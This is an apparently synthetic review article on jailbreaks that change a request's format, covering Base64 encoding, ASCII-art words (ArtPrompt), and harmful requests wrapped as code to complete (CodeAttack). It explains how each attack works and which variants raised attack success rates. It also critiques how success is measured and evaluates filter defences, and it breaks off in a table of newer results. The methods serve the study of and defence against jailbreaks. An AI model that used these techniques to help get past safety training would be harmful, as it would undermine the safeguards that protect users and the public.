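# Format and modality shifts as jailbreaks: ASCII art, code wrappers and text in images

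## Safety training and inputs it did not cover

A jailbreak changes a request so that a language model answers it despite being trained to refuse. A format-shift jailbreak keeps the meaning of a harmful request and changes its form. The attacker may draw a word out of keyboard characters (ASCII art), place the request inside a program for the model to complete (a code wrapper), or write it into a picture (a typographic image). Developers teach refusal mostly with plain-text examples, although the same models also read code, many scripts and often images. Experiments have given mixed results on whether refusal carries over to those other formats.

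### Pretraining and safety training

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the model processes vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody labels this text as good or bad, so the resulting model can continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages that usually follow. The developer first trains the model on responses that people wrote to sample requests. In the next stage, preference learning, people compare or score the model's responses, and training pushes the model towards the ones they liked. The preference data reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and harmlessness includes declining instructions that could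 hurt someone.

Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is a response that declines a request, and an over-refusal is one that declines a harmless request.

A model's refusals come from a tendency it learned from examples, not from a list of forbidden topics, and those examples are few compared with the pretraining text. Peláez-González and colleagues describe the pretraining text as a large domain containing two smaller ones, which hold the helpful and the harmful examples used in preference learning. No preference dataset can cover the entire larger domain, and the model's behaviour becomes hard to predict in the uncovered regions. They also concede that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

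### How a language model acquires vision

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It has three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, set out compactly. An image encoder E cuts the image x into patches and turns each patch into a vector, which gives V = E(x). A small connector P (also called a projector) converts each of those vectors into one of the size that the language model uses for its own tokens, which gives Z = P(V). The language model f then receives the converted patches followed by the embedded words of the question q, and assigns a probability to each possible answer a:

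p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

The language model processes the patches as if they were tokens, so it need not have been trained on images. Lee and colleagues froze all the weights of GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and of an encoder with about 400 million, and trained only a connector with 50 million. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that come with images, accuracy was 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them. Any refusal behavior in a frozen language model of this kind was learned from text.

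Many earlier systems followed a similar order, with some later tuning. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) recounts that LLaVA, an open vision-language model, joined a ready-made image encoder to Vicuna, a chat model already tuned for text conversation. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes a recipe in which the developer first trains the connector on captioned images while the language model stays frozen, then trains all the parts together on instructions. If the developer starts from a safety-trained chat model and adds no harmful images at the second stage, the resulting system can read a harmful request in an image but has been trained to refuse such requests only when they are typed.

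Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token inside GLM-5.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. The similarity rose from 0.02 where the images enter to 0.46 at the twelfth layer and 0.91 at layer 77, close to the output. A refusal mechanism that acts late in the network might therefore treat words and pictures alike, while one that depends on the early layers might not.

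The text-first history does not apply to every model. Lee and colleagues say that developers now build most vision-language models by updating the encoder and the language model together on mixed data. If such a model is less likely to refuse a request that comes as an image, the order of training cannot be the whole explanation. Its safety data might still contain few harmful images, but that would need separate evidence.

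### Two ways for safety training to fail

The hypothesis that refusal stops short of the model's abilities comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two failure modes.

The first is competing objectives, in which a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions or continue text and its training to refuse. For instance, an attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless by itself, so the model tends to comply, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6%.

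Mismatched generalization is a failure in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. Their main example was Base64, a scheme that computers use to send binary data as text, turning every three bytes into four printable characters. In Base64 the question "How do I bake bread?" becomes:

`SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=`

A model trained on enough Base64 during pretraining can decode this line and reply with flour, water and yeast, but the people who assembled its safety data had little reason to include harmful requests in Base64. Wei and colleagues inferred that the model answers such requests because it was never trained to refuse them. They could not check this directly because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

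They tested 30 methods, including an unmodified control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main set held 32 harmful prompts, half from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which testers deliberately attack a model. A second set held 317 prompts that GPT-4 generated and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer in plain form. This set stayed unseen until data collection was over. The researchers labelled every response by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear. They also ran variants of the Base64 attack to test its components separately. The table gives the share of the 32 prompts that got a harmful answer.

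| Form of the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request, no other text | 16% | 3% |
| Base64 request with an instruction to respond to it | 9% | 0% |
| Plain request, answer to be in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 request, answer to be in Base64 | 34% | 38% |

Each of the 32 prompts accounts for about three percentage points, so encoding the request raised GPT-4's harmful answers from one to three or five and barely changed Claude's. The attack became strong only when the prompt also instructed the model to encode its answer. Wei and colleagues noticed this and suggested that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses. Asking for an agreeable opening works on the same principle. Much of the effect in their clearest case of mismatched generalization therefore comes from something close to competing objectives.

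The strongest attacks deliberately mixed the two. One combined Base64 with an agreeable opening, rules against typical refusal phrases, and constraints on style, format and content. It got harmful answers to 94% of the 32 prompts from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude v1.3. On the 317 held-out prompts, the rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude v1.3. An attacker who could choose the best method for each prompt succeeded on all 32 with both models. With only three methods to choose from, the attacker succeeded on 96% of the held-out prompts with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3. These figures show that the models of early 2023 were easy to break, but not how much the format contributed.

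Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answer under the role-play attack that worked on 75% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4. This suggests that Anthropic had trained it against role play, but other attack methods still worked on it. The model also failed to answer a harmless control question under two of the role-play prompts.

### Whether scale closes the gap

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove either failure. They traced competing objectives to what training optimizes. The published objective behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalizes the model for drifting from its pretrained state and rewards it for continuing to predict pretraining text, so even safety training has to be balanced against those aims. They argued that mismatched generalization could get worse with size, because a larger model can read more kinds of input and might not refuse harmful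 requests in the new ones. In their example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow Base64, and 91% of its responses to the full Base64 attack were unclear, while GPT-4 could follow it and answered a third of the harmful prompts.

They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they guard. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will let through harmful requests and answers encoded in it. The point about filters is hard to dispute. The prediction about scale has weaker support, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differ in much besides size, and a model that decodes better may also be better at recognizing what it has decoded.

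Later tests support the narrower claim that a model must be able to read an encoded prompt for the attack to work. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models in its tests could decode ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either, so those attacks could not work. On two Qwen2.5 models that could read Base64, the Base64 attack drew responses above a modest harmfulness threshold for 20.9% and 17.8% of 150 prompts.

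### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence on jailbreaks is reported as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces a response that a stated judge rates as harmful within a stated number of tries. Changing the judge or the number of tries can greatly change the rate.

The simplest judge searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used this judge to score an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A second judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers examined 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that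 31 only translated the request back into English.

The number of tries matters under the best-of-k rule, which counts a request as broken if any of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.01, 90 tries raise this chance from 1% to about 60%, though the model is no easier to break on any single try. They also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. A single try had broken none of the requests, but after a hundred tries the stricter judge counted half of them as broken.

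Published comparisons of attacks often don't account for how many responses each attack gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a comparison that used the best of 392 responses for one attack and a single response for another to conclude that the first was more effective. They also show that a judge's errors can distort results. If a is the true success rate, a judge that recognizes a fraction t of real successes and wrongly passes a fraction f of failures will on average report a rate of t × a + f × (1 − a). In their illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because the mix of missed successes and wrongly passed failures differs. Unusual formats make this sort of error more likely, because garbled or off-topic text may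 fool a judge that does well on clean prose.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a widely used scoring method around the usefulness of the answer. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

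They compared this with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, while their own rubric overstated it by 0.012.

Souly and colleagues suspected that the older judges were missing how much the jailbreaks themselves damaged a model's answers, and ran two experiments to isolate this effect. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model that its makers had trained not to refuse. Because Dolphin was already willing to answer, any difference in answer quality had to come from the jailbreak. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that did most to suppress refusal in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers. Two attacks that reword the request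 persuasively in plain language were exceptions and remained effective. The researchers note that the loss often seemed greatest with unusual encodings. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports the same for ciphers and rare languages, and warns that these attacks may become more dangerous as models get better at reading them.

### Reading, refusing and answering

An attack through an unusual format can fail at three points, and it helps to write them separately:

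P(success) = P(the model recovers the request) × P(it does not refuse, given that) × P(the answer is useful, given both)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester sends harmful requests in some odd format to an older and a newer model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers the request | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Does not refuse, given recovery | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Answer is useful, given both | 0.80 | 0.90 |
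| Success rate | 0.144 | 0.324 |

The older model looks twice as safe by attack success rate, but it refuses only 10% of the harmful requests it can read, while the newer model refuses 60%. The older model's advantage comes entirely from poor reading and would vanish if it learned the format. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would reverse the ranking. If the unread requests all produce rambling text with no refusal in it, that judge would report an attack success rate of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 98% for the older model and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46% for the newer one. Among real models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 show the same pattern on Base64.

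In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) rewrote 200 harmful Arabic requests in Arabizi, the Latin spelling that many Arabic speakers use online. Across ten open models, the average refusal rate fell from 93.2% to 25.4%. But only 5.0% of the Arabizi responses were on topic, and 64.2% were about something else. A second judge checked the on-topic answers from all the scripts in the study and found specific harmful content in 1.0% of the 12,000 responses.

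Bin Safi tested the obvious explanation, that the models could not read Arabizi, by showing each model a rewritten request with four candidate meanings and recording which one it rated most probable. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time, though it refused only 5% of the same requests. With the options in English, the figure dropped to 56.5%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing among four meanings is easier than working one out unaided, but a model may be able to recover a request when asked to and still not do so while responding. The formula should count only recovery while responding. When the prompt told models to decode the text first and then answer their own decoding, refusal rose in eleven of fifteen combinations of model and script. This partly fits mismatched generalization, since refusal returned once the request was in familiar writing, but the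 harmful answers that the hypothesis also predicts mostly did not appear. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well read Arabizi without being told to.

### Separating the format from the instructions

Besides the converted request, attack prompts usually include an explanation of the format and instructions for handling it, and they often restrict the form of the answer. A successful attack therefore has two competing explanations. The format may prevent a refusal because the model understands the words but its safety training does not lead it to refuse them in that form. Alternatively, the attack may succeed because the accompanying instructions give the model a task to finish, in which case they would have much the same effect with a request in plain text.

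Separating the effect of the format from the effect of the instructions requires a matched comparison. A model gets the same request in two formats, and everything else, including the judge and the number of tries, is kept as similar as possible. Refusals should drop when only the format changes if the format is responsible, but if the instructions are responsible, adding them around a plain request should also lower refusals.

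Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran this comparison on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sent each request as plain text, as plain text inside the attack's template, and inside the same template with the request's letters replaced by look-alike characters from other alphabets. They also sent harmless requests on matching themes, which most attack studies leave out. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With the template and look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both. A study of the harmful requests alone would have recorded a slight gain in safety, even though the model had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can also refuse requests it cannot read. Mistral-7B could not decode a mathematical bold typeface at all, and it refused every request written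 in it, harmful or harmless.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. With the look-alike characters, this difference shrank clearly in three of the four models. The template accounted for the decrease in two of those models, and the characters accounted for it in the third.

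## ASCII art: words drawn with characters

A person can read the word in this drawing at a glance:

```
#   #  ###
#   #   #
#####   #
#   #   #
#   #  ###
```

A language model receives the drawing as a single string of 51 characters, including line breaks. The left stroke of the H consists of the 1st, 12th, 22nd, 32nd and 42nd characters, with parts of the other strokes in between. Before the model processes the string, a program called a tokenizer groups neighbouring characters into tokens, so a run of spaces might become one token and a row of hashes another. None of these tokens is associated with greetings. The same word typed normally takes one or two tokens, which appeared in many sentences in the model's training data. To find the H, the model has to work out which hashes stand above each other, which requires keeping track of how many characters each token covers and how many have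 come since the last line break.

In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) suspect that tokenization is the main reason language models are bad at recognizing such drawings. In their example, the tokenizer cut a small drawing of a dog into 13 tokens that ignored its vertical structure. Their evidence that tokenization is the cause is indirect. Models given a drawing as text did best when it was small, with its telltale features in neighbouring characters, while models given an image of it did better with larger drawings.

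The order of the characters matters too, because a language model processes text from beginning to end, and later tokens cannot affect how it processes earlier ones. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), a report of preliminary experiments at Anthropic, gives an example from Claude Haiku 3.5. One of the model's features (patterns of internal activity that track concepts) responded both to descriptions of eyes in several languages and to the characters standing for eyes in an ASCII face. An @ sign by itself did not activate the feature. The top of the head had to come first, and the response disappeared when the researchers moved the eyes above the head. A drawing can therefore activate the same internal concept as a word. The experiments used pictures, though, and drawn words may be harder for a model to recognize.

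### ArtPrompt and its reading test

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used drawn words in an attack called ArtPrompt. The attacker replaces the word most likely to trigger a refusal with a drawing, adds instructions for reading it, and leaves the rest of the request in ordinary English. The model can recover the word by decoding the drawing or by guessing from the rest of the sentence, as it could guess "bread" in "How do I bake a loaf of ...?" Jiang and colleagues designed the attack with both methods in mind. They argued that safety training teaches models to interpret text only through the meanings of its words, which leaves them vulnerable to a word that appears only as a shape.

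The Vision-in-Text Challenge (ViTC) is a benchmark that tests how well models read characters drawn in ASCII art. It contains 8,424 single letters and digits in 234 fonts, and 8,000 sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts. GPT-4 did best, getting 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences completely right. Giving the models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step helped only a little.

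A second measure gave partial credit for each matching character. An early version of GPT-3.5 scored 54.39% on the sequences by this measure, though it got only 0.01% of them completely right. If it had missed exactly one character in every sequence, it would have scored about 53.8%, so the measure must also have credited answers with extra or misplaced characters. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how much of a word the model could make out.

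The scores for complete answers probably understate how often the models recovered the word during the attack. Accuracy varied widely by font, and ArtPrompt used fonts that all the models read comparatively well. ViTC also showed the characters alone, without a sentence to narrow the possibilities.

### Results on 50 harmful requests

Jiang and colleagues tested ArtPrompt on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and used GPT-4 to rate each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack. Averaged over five models, 84% of the responses were not refusals, but only 52% were rated 5. When the same requests were sent in plain text, the averages were 2% and 1%.

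| Model | ViTC single characters | ViTC sequences | Not refused | Rated maximally harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.50% | 0.10% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 25.19% | 3.26% | 98% | 32% |
| Claude 2 | 11.16% | 0.25% | 60% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.00% | 0.31% | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.01% | 0.44% | 68% | 20% |

These attack results come from a setting that allowed several fonts, which can give each request more than one chance. *ArtPerception* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a later study of ASCII-art attacks, put ArtPrompt's maximum at 150 queries per request. With one font, the average share of responses that were not refusals fell to 73%, and the share rated maximally harmful fell to 36%. On GPT-4, only 16% of responses got the top rating. Even these figures somewhat favor the attack, because the single font was the one with the highest success rate.

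The gap between the two scores is widest for GPT-4, which hardly ever refused but gave a maximally harmful answer to only a third of the requests. It may have misread the word, or understood the request and answered vaguely. The published scores do not separate these cases.

The phrase search and the GPT-4 judge can also give contradictory results. Jiang and colleagues ran several other attacks for comparison, including GCG, which adds a computer-optimized string of characters to the request. For GCG on GPT-3.5, the phrase search counted 30% of the responses as non-refusals, but the judge rated 54% as maximally harmful. At least 24% of the responses must have contained a refusal phrase and still received the top harmfulness rating.

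ArtPrompt had the highest average success rate of the attacks in the study, but two attacks that optimize the wording of the prompt did better on Llama 2. On Gemini, an attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction succeeded 78% of the time, slightly more often than ArtPrompt. Some of these models were also easy to break with ordinary language.

### How much depends on reading

ASCII art fits mismatched generalization less well than Base64 did with GPT-4, because none of the five models could reliably read even short drawn sequences. Comparing the models also does not show how much reading ability affects the attack's success. Llama 2 was the worst reader of single characters and had the lowest attack success rate, but GPT-4 was the best reader and had the second lowest. The models also differ in their safety training, so changing the drawing or the reading ability of a single model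 is more informative.

Jiang and colleagues made the drawings harder to read by arranging the characters vertically. In the setting with several fonts, the average share of maximally harmful answers fell from 52% to 31%. It fell from 78% to 40% on GPT-3.5 and from 52% to 16% on Claude, but hardly changed on Gemini. Fonts that the models read poorly lowered the average less, to 38%. The attack therefore seems to require that a model can read the drawings to some extent. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how well their models read the vertical drawings, but Yang and colleagues later found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B read vertical text poorly without help.

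Misreading cannot account for the whole decrease. If the models had only misread the word and answered some other question, the share of non-refusals would have stayed about the same, but it fell from 84% to 64%. Models may refuse more often when a prompt looks strange and they cannot decode it, as Mistral-7B did with the bold typeface in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A reply saying that the model cannot identify the word might also contain a stock refusal phrase.

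In the single-font setting, hiding a second word raised the average share of non-refusals from 73% to 84% but lowered the share of maximally harmful answers from 36% to 32%. With more of the request hidden, the models had less reason to refuse it and less information for answering it.

In the most direct test of reading, Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single characters in ViTC and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 10.26% to 71.54%. When they repeated the single-font attack, the share of maximally harmful answers fell from 72% to 64%, or from 36 of the 50 requests to 32. They took this as a sign that teaching models to read ASCII art could make them safer.

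That conclusion rests on a difference of four requests. Treating the two runs as independent samples of 50 gives a standard error of about nine percentage points for the difference, which is more than the difference itself. Fine-tuning can also change more than a model's reading, and the accuracy test used single characters, so it didn't measure how well the tuned model read whole words. The experiment does show that a sevenfold gain in reading single characters made little difference to the attack. GPT-3.5 could probably already work out most of the hidden words from the more legible font or from the rest of the sentence.

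Yang and colleagues studied how Llama-3-8B's ability to read ASCII art relates to the success of attacks that use it. They had the model read harmless strings of letters under various settings, then ran attacks with eight of those settings. They measured exact accuracy and an error score, which is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's answer, divided by twice the length of the right answer. A perfect answer scores 0, and reading BREAD as BROAD scores 1 / (2 × 5) = 0.1. The table gives the correlations between reading and attack results.

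| Result of the attack | Correlation with exact accuracy | Correlation with 1 minus the edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmfulness | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Share of maximally harmful answers | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Share of non-refusals | 0.42 | 0.05 |

In settings where the model read the drawn words better, it tended to give more harmful answers, but there was no clear link between reading and refusal. In the formula for a successful attack, this would mean that reading affects whether the model recovers the request and has little bearing on whether it refuses. The evidence on refusal is weak, though, because there were only eight settings. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.05 across eight points is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.7 to 0.7. The drawing and the instructions also changed together between settings, so something other than reading could have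 made some settings more effective.

This finding can be consistent with the fine-tuning experiment. Reading ability may matter until the model can make out the word and add little after that. GPT-3.5 could have been past that point with a legible font, while Llama-3-8B was well short of it in many settings. Before any tuning of the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on strings of four to ten letters was 64.5% with one font and at or near zero with several others.

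Two controls would help settle the question. Replacing the drawing with meaningless characters would show how often a model guesses the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Writing the word in plain letters inside the same instructions would show how much the instructions contribute. Jiang and colleagues compared the attack only with bare requests, which have neither the drawing nor the instructions.

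Yang and colleagues reran ArtPrompt on four open models with 160 harmful requests and compared the results with the same requests in plain text. ArtPrompt raised the share of maximally harmful answers from 1% to 12% on Gemma-2-9B, from 2% to 11% on Llama-3-8B and from 4% to 27% on Qwen2-7B. On Mistral-7B, however, the share was 45% in plain text and 42.5% with ArtPrompt. Without the plain-text results, Mistral would have seemed the most vulnerable to ArtPrompt, even though the ASCII art did not increase its share of maximally harmful answers.

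### Early defences

Jiang and colleagues also tried three defences that were already in use against other attacks. The first blocks prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. For a text of n tokens x₁, ..., xₙ, the usual definition is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity filters block prompts whose tokens are hard to predict, so they catch attacks that add strings of gibberish. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely options. The researchers calculated perplexity with the small language model GPT-2 and set the limit at 175.57, the highest value among the plain AdvBench requests. Nearly all the ArtPrompt prompts passed, and the average success rate in the setting with several fonts fell only from 52% to 50%. The drawings consist largely of repeated characters,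 which are easy to predict.

The second defence had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. This lowered the attack's average success rate to 39%, the lowest of the three defences. But non-refusals rose from 84% to 91%, probably because paraphrasing often damaged the drawing and left a request that the target had no reason to refuse. Success fell from 52% to 8% on Claude but rose from 20% to 30% on Llama 2. GPT-3.5 was not instructed to decode the drawing, so this defence differs from those that first convert an unusual input to plain text.

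The third defence, retokenization, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's usual merges, so that the same text arrives in smaller pieces. The attack's average success rate stayed at 52%. It fell on GPT-3.5 and Claude, but rose on GPT-4 from 32% to 56%. Jiang and colleagues guessed that the added spaces acted as a new font that was even less likely to trigger a refusal. Smaller tokens may also have made the columns of the drawing easier to follow, as Jia and colleagues' hypothesis would predict. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

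### Newer models

Yang and colleagues seem to have published the most recent test of such an attack on leading commercial models. They sent the same 160 requests once each to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, using a setting they had chosen for Llama-3-8B. The share of maximally harmful answers was 41.25% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude and 61.25% for DeepSeek. The example of Mistral shows that a comparison with plain requests can matter, but Yang and colleagues do not give those figures, so it is unclear how much the drawings contributed.

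They also put separate safety filters around the models. The most effective was Azure Content Safety, a commercial service from Microsoft, which lowered the attack's success rate to 25% on GPT-4o, 10% on Claude and 36.25% on DeepSeek. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, worked nearly as well on Claude and DeepSeek but had little effect on GPT-4o.

Newer tests of reading use pictures of things like animals and vehicles, not drawn words. Jia and colleagues gave models 3,526 drawings by human artists, with four possible answers for each. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.9% of the time when it received the drawings as text and 87.8% when it received them as images. People got 98.3% right, and guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, from the previous generation, scored 43.4% on the text version, so reading had improved but was still far from reliable.

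Scores also depend heavily on the test. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar four-choice format with different drawings, and GPT-4o got about 76% right from text alone. Part of the difference is probably that Jia and colleagues had removed written words from their drawings and taken the wrong answers from related concepts, so a model might have to tell one animal from another.

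Recognition is much worse when models have no list of answers to choose from. In *Unlocking the Latent Canvas*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to name what 200 drawings showed. GPT-5.2 was right 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 15% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 30.5%. This task is closer to an attack, where the model has to work out the hidden word unaided. But a drawn word may be easier to identify than a picture, because it is made from a small set of letters and usually has a sentence around it.

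No published study appears to have measured ArtPrompt or a close relative on the leading models of 2026. The closest is a broader benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, in which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran a range of known text attacks on eight open-weight models. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the unmodified requests to 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues keep the list of attacks secret to limit misuse, and they report no separate figure for ASCII art. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The possible reasons they list include failure to interpret the altered prompts, real robustness, errors by the judge and refusals triggered by the look of the attack. If a current model resisted ArtPrompt, it would be similarly unclear whether the model was robust or had failed to interpret the prompt.

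## Harmful requests presented as code to complete

An ASCII-art attack may fail only because the model can't read the drawn word. Models are less likely to misread code, because pretraining data includes large amounts of it and people use chat models every day to explain, repair and finish programs. A capable model can usually recover a request from a short program, so the outcome depends mainly on whether it refuses. A code wrapper is therefore a clearer test of mismatched generalization than a drawing.

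When a request is presented as an unfinished program, the model may answer because it has been given something to complete rather than because the request is in code. Completion framing, which presents a request as an unfinished list or program to fill in, does not require code. FigStep, an image-based attack, also uses it.

### CodeAttack

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turned harmful requests into unfinished programs with three parts. Suppose the request is "Bake a loaf of bread". The first part stores these words in a data structure, a container for information. The second is a function that reassembles the sentence from them. The third is an empty list for the steps of the task, which the model has to fill in to complete the program. Here it would add mixing, kneading, letting the dough rise and baking, which answers the request even though the prompt never asks a question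 in the ordinary way.

The researchers compared three containers. A string holds the request as one readable sentence. A queue holds the separate words in their normal order. A stack gives back the last item first, so the program must load the words in reverse, starting with "bread".

They sent all 520 AdvBench requests to eight models, once each, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. In a check against human raters, GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict 95% of the time. The table gives the attack success rates.

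| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

Ren and colleagues say that CodeAttack gets past the safeguards of all eight models they tested more than 80% of the time. That figure uses the most successful container for each model. No single container reached 80% on all eight. The string version succeeded on only 12% of the requests with the later GPT-4, and the stack version succeeded on 54% with Llama 2 7B.

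Even the weakest version of the attack, in which a program held each request as a readable string, got harmful answers to 12% of a subset of 50 requests from the later GPT-4 and 24% from Claude 2. Neither model gave any harmful answers when the same requests were in plain text.

### Distance from natural language

Ren and colleagues proposed that safety training generalizes less well the further a prompt is from natural language, because its examples are in natural language. They ranked the containers by intuition from the string, the closest to natural language, to the stack, the furthest from it, and the averages rise in that order.

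Among individual models, success rose at both steps only for Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4. These three gained about 50 points each from queue to stack and account for the entire increase in the average, since the other five models lost between 3 and 34 points. Success on both Llama 2 models rose by at least 50 points from string to queue, as the hypothesis predicts, but fell from queue to stack.

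The researchers attribute those losses to poor comprehension. Weaker models had trouble rebuilding the sentence from a stack and tended to take its first word as the whole task, so not every model can understand a request presented as code. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (2024) found a similar pattern in other code-based attacks. Simpler ones worked better on GPT-3.5 and on coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, while more complex ones did as well or better on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

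This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an increase in harmful answers counts as support while a decrease can be attributed to the model misreading the prompt. Testing harmless requests in the same containers would show how often each model rebuilt the sentence. Researchers could then compare success rates among the prompts that the model had understood.

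With the request in a string, changing the program from Python to Go raised the attack's success rate from 24% to 74% on Claude 2 and from 12% to 40% on the later GPT-4. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety training generalizes less well to less popular languages, since Go makes up a much smaller share of public code collections than Python. But C++ is also popular, and its success rate on Claude 2 was 72%, almost the same as Go's. GPT-4 translated the programs automatically, so they may have differed in more than language. On GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, success rates were at least 90% in all three languages, which leaves little room for a difference.

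CodeLlama 70B, a version of Llama 2 70B with further training on code, gave harmful answers to 93% of the string prompts, compared with 40% for Llama 2. Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that more training in a domain can increase the risk there. CodeLlama's better understanding of code seems unlikely to be the cause, because the gap was widest for the string, where the request is easiest to read, and only three points for the queue. CodeLlama may have had a stronger tendency to complete programs, or the extra training may have weakened its refusals in general. Comparing the two models on plain requests could test the second explanation.

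The researchers' explanation is that models learn during code training to prioritize completing a program accurately over avoiding harm. To test this, they added a harmless sorting program to the queue prompts. The attack's success rate rose from 32% to 42% on the later GPT-4 (five more requests out of 50) and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2 (nine more). Adding the same program to plain requests had no effect. The samples are small, but the results suggest that adding code helps the attack only when the model also has a program to complete.

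The form of the answer also mattered. When the steps were requested in a comment (a note in ordinary language that a computer ignores) instead of through a list to fill in, success on Claude Instant fell from 92% to 42%, even though the request was a readable string in both versions. Ren and colleagues present CodeAttack as a case of mismatched generalization, but a learned preference for finishing the program is closer to competing objectives.

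### Newer models

In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) retested CodeAttack on eight later models, along with several other attacks. The others that use code include CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request, and their own CodeMimicry, which presents the request as an unfinished program. The table shows success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Model | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
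|---|---|---|---|
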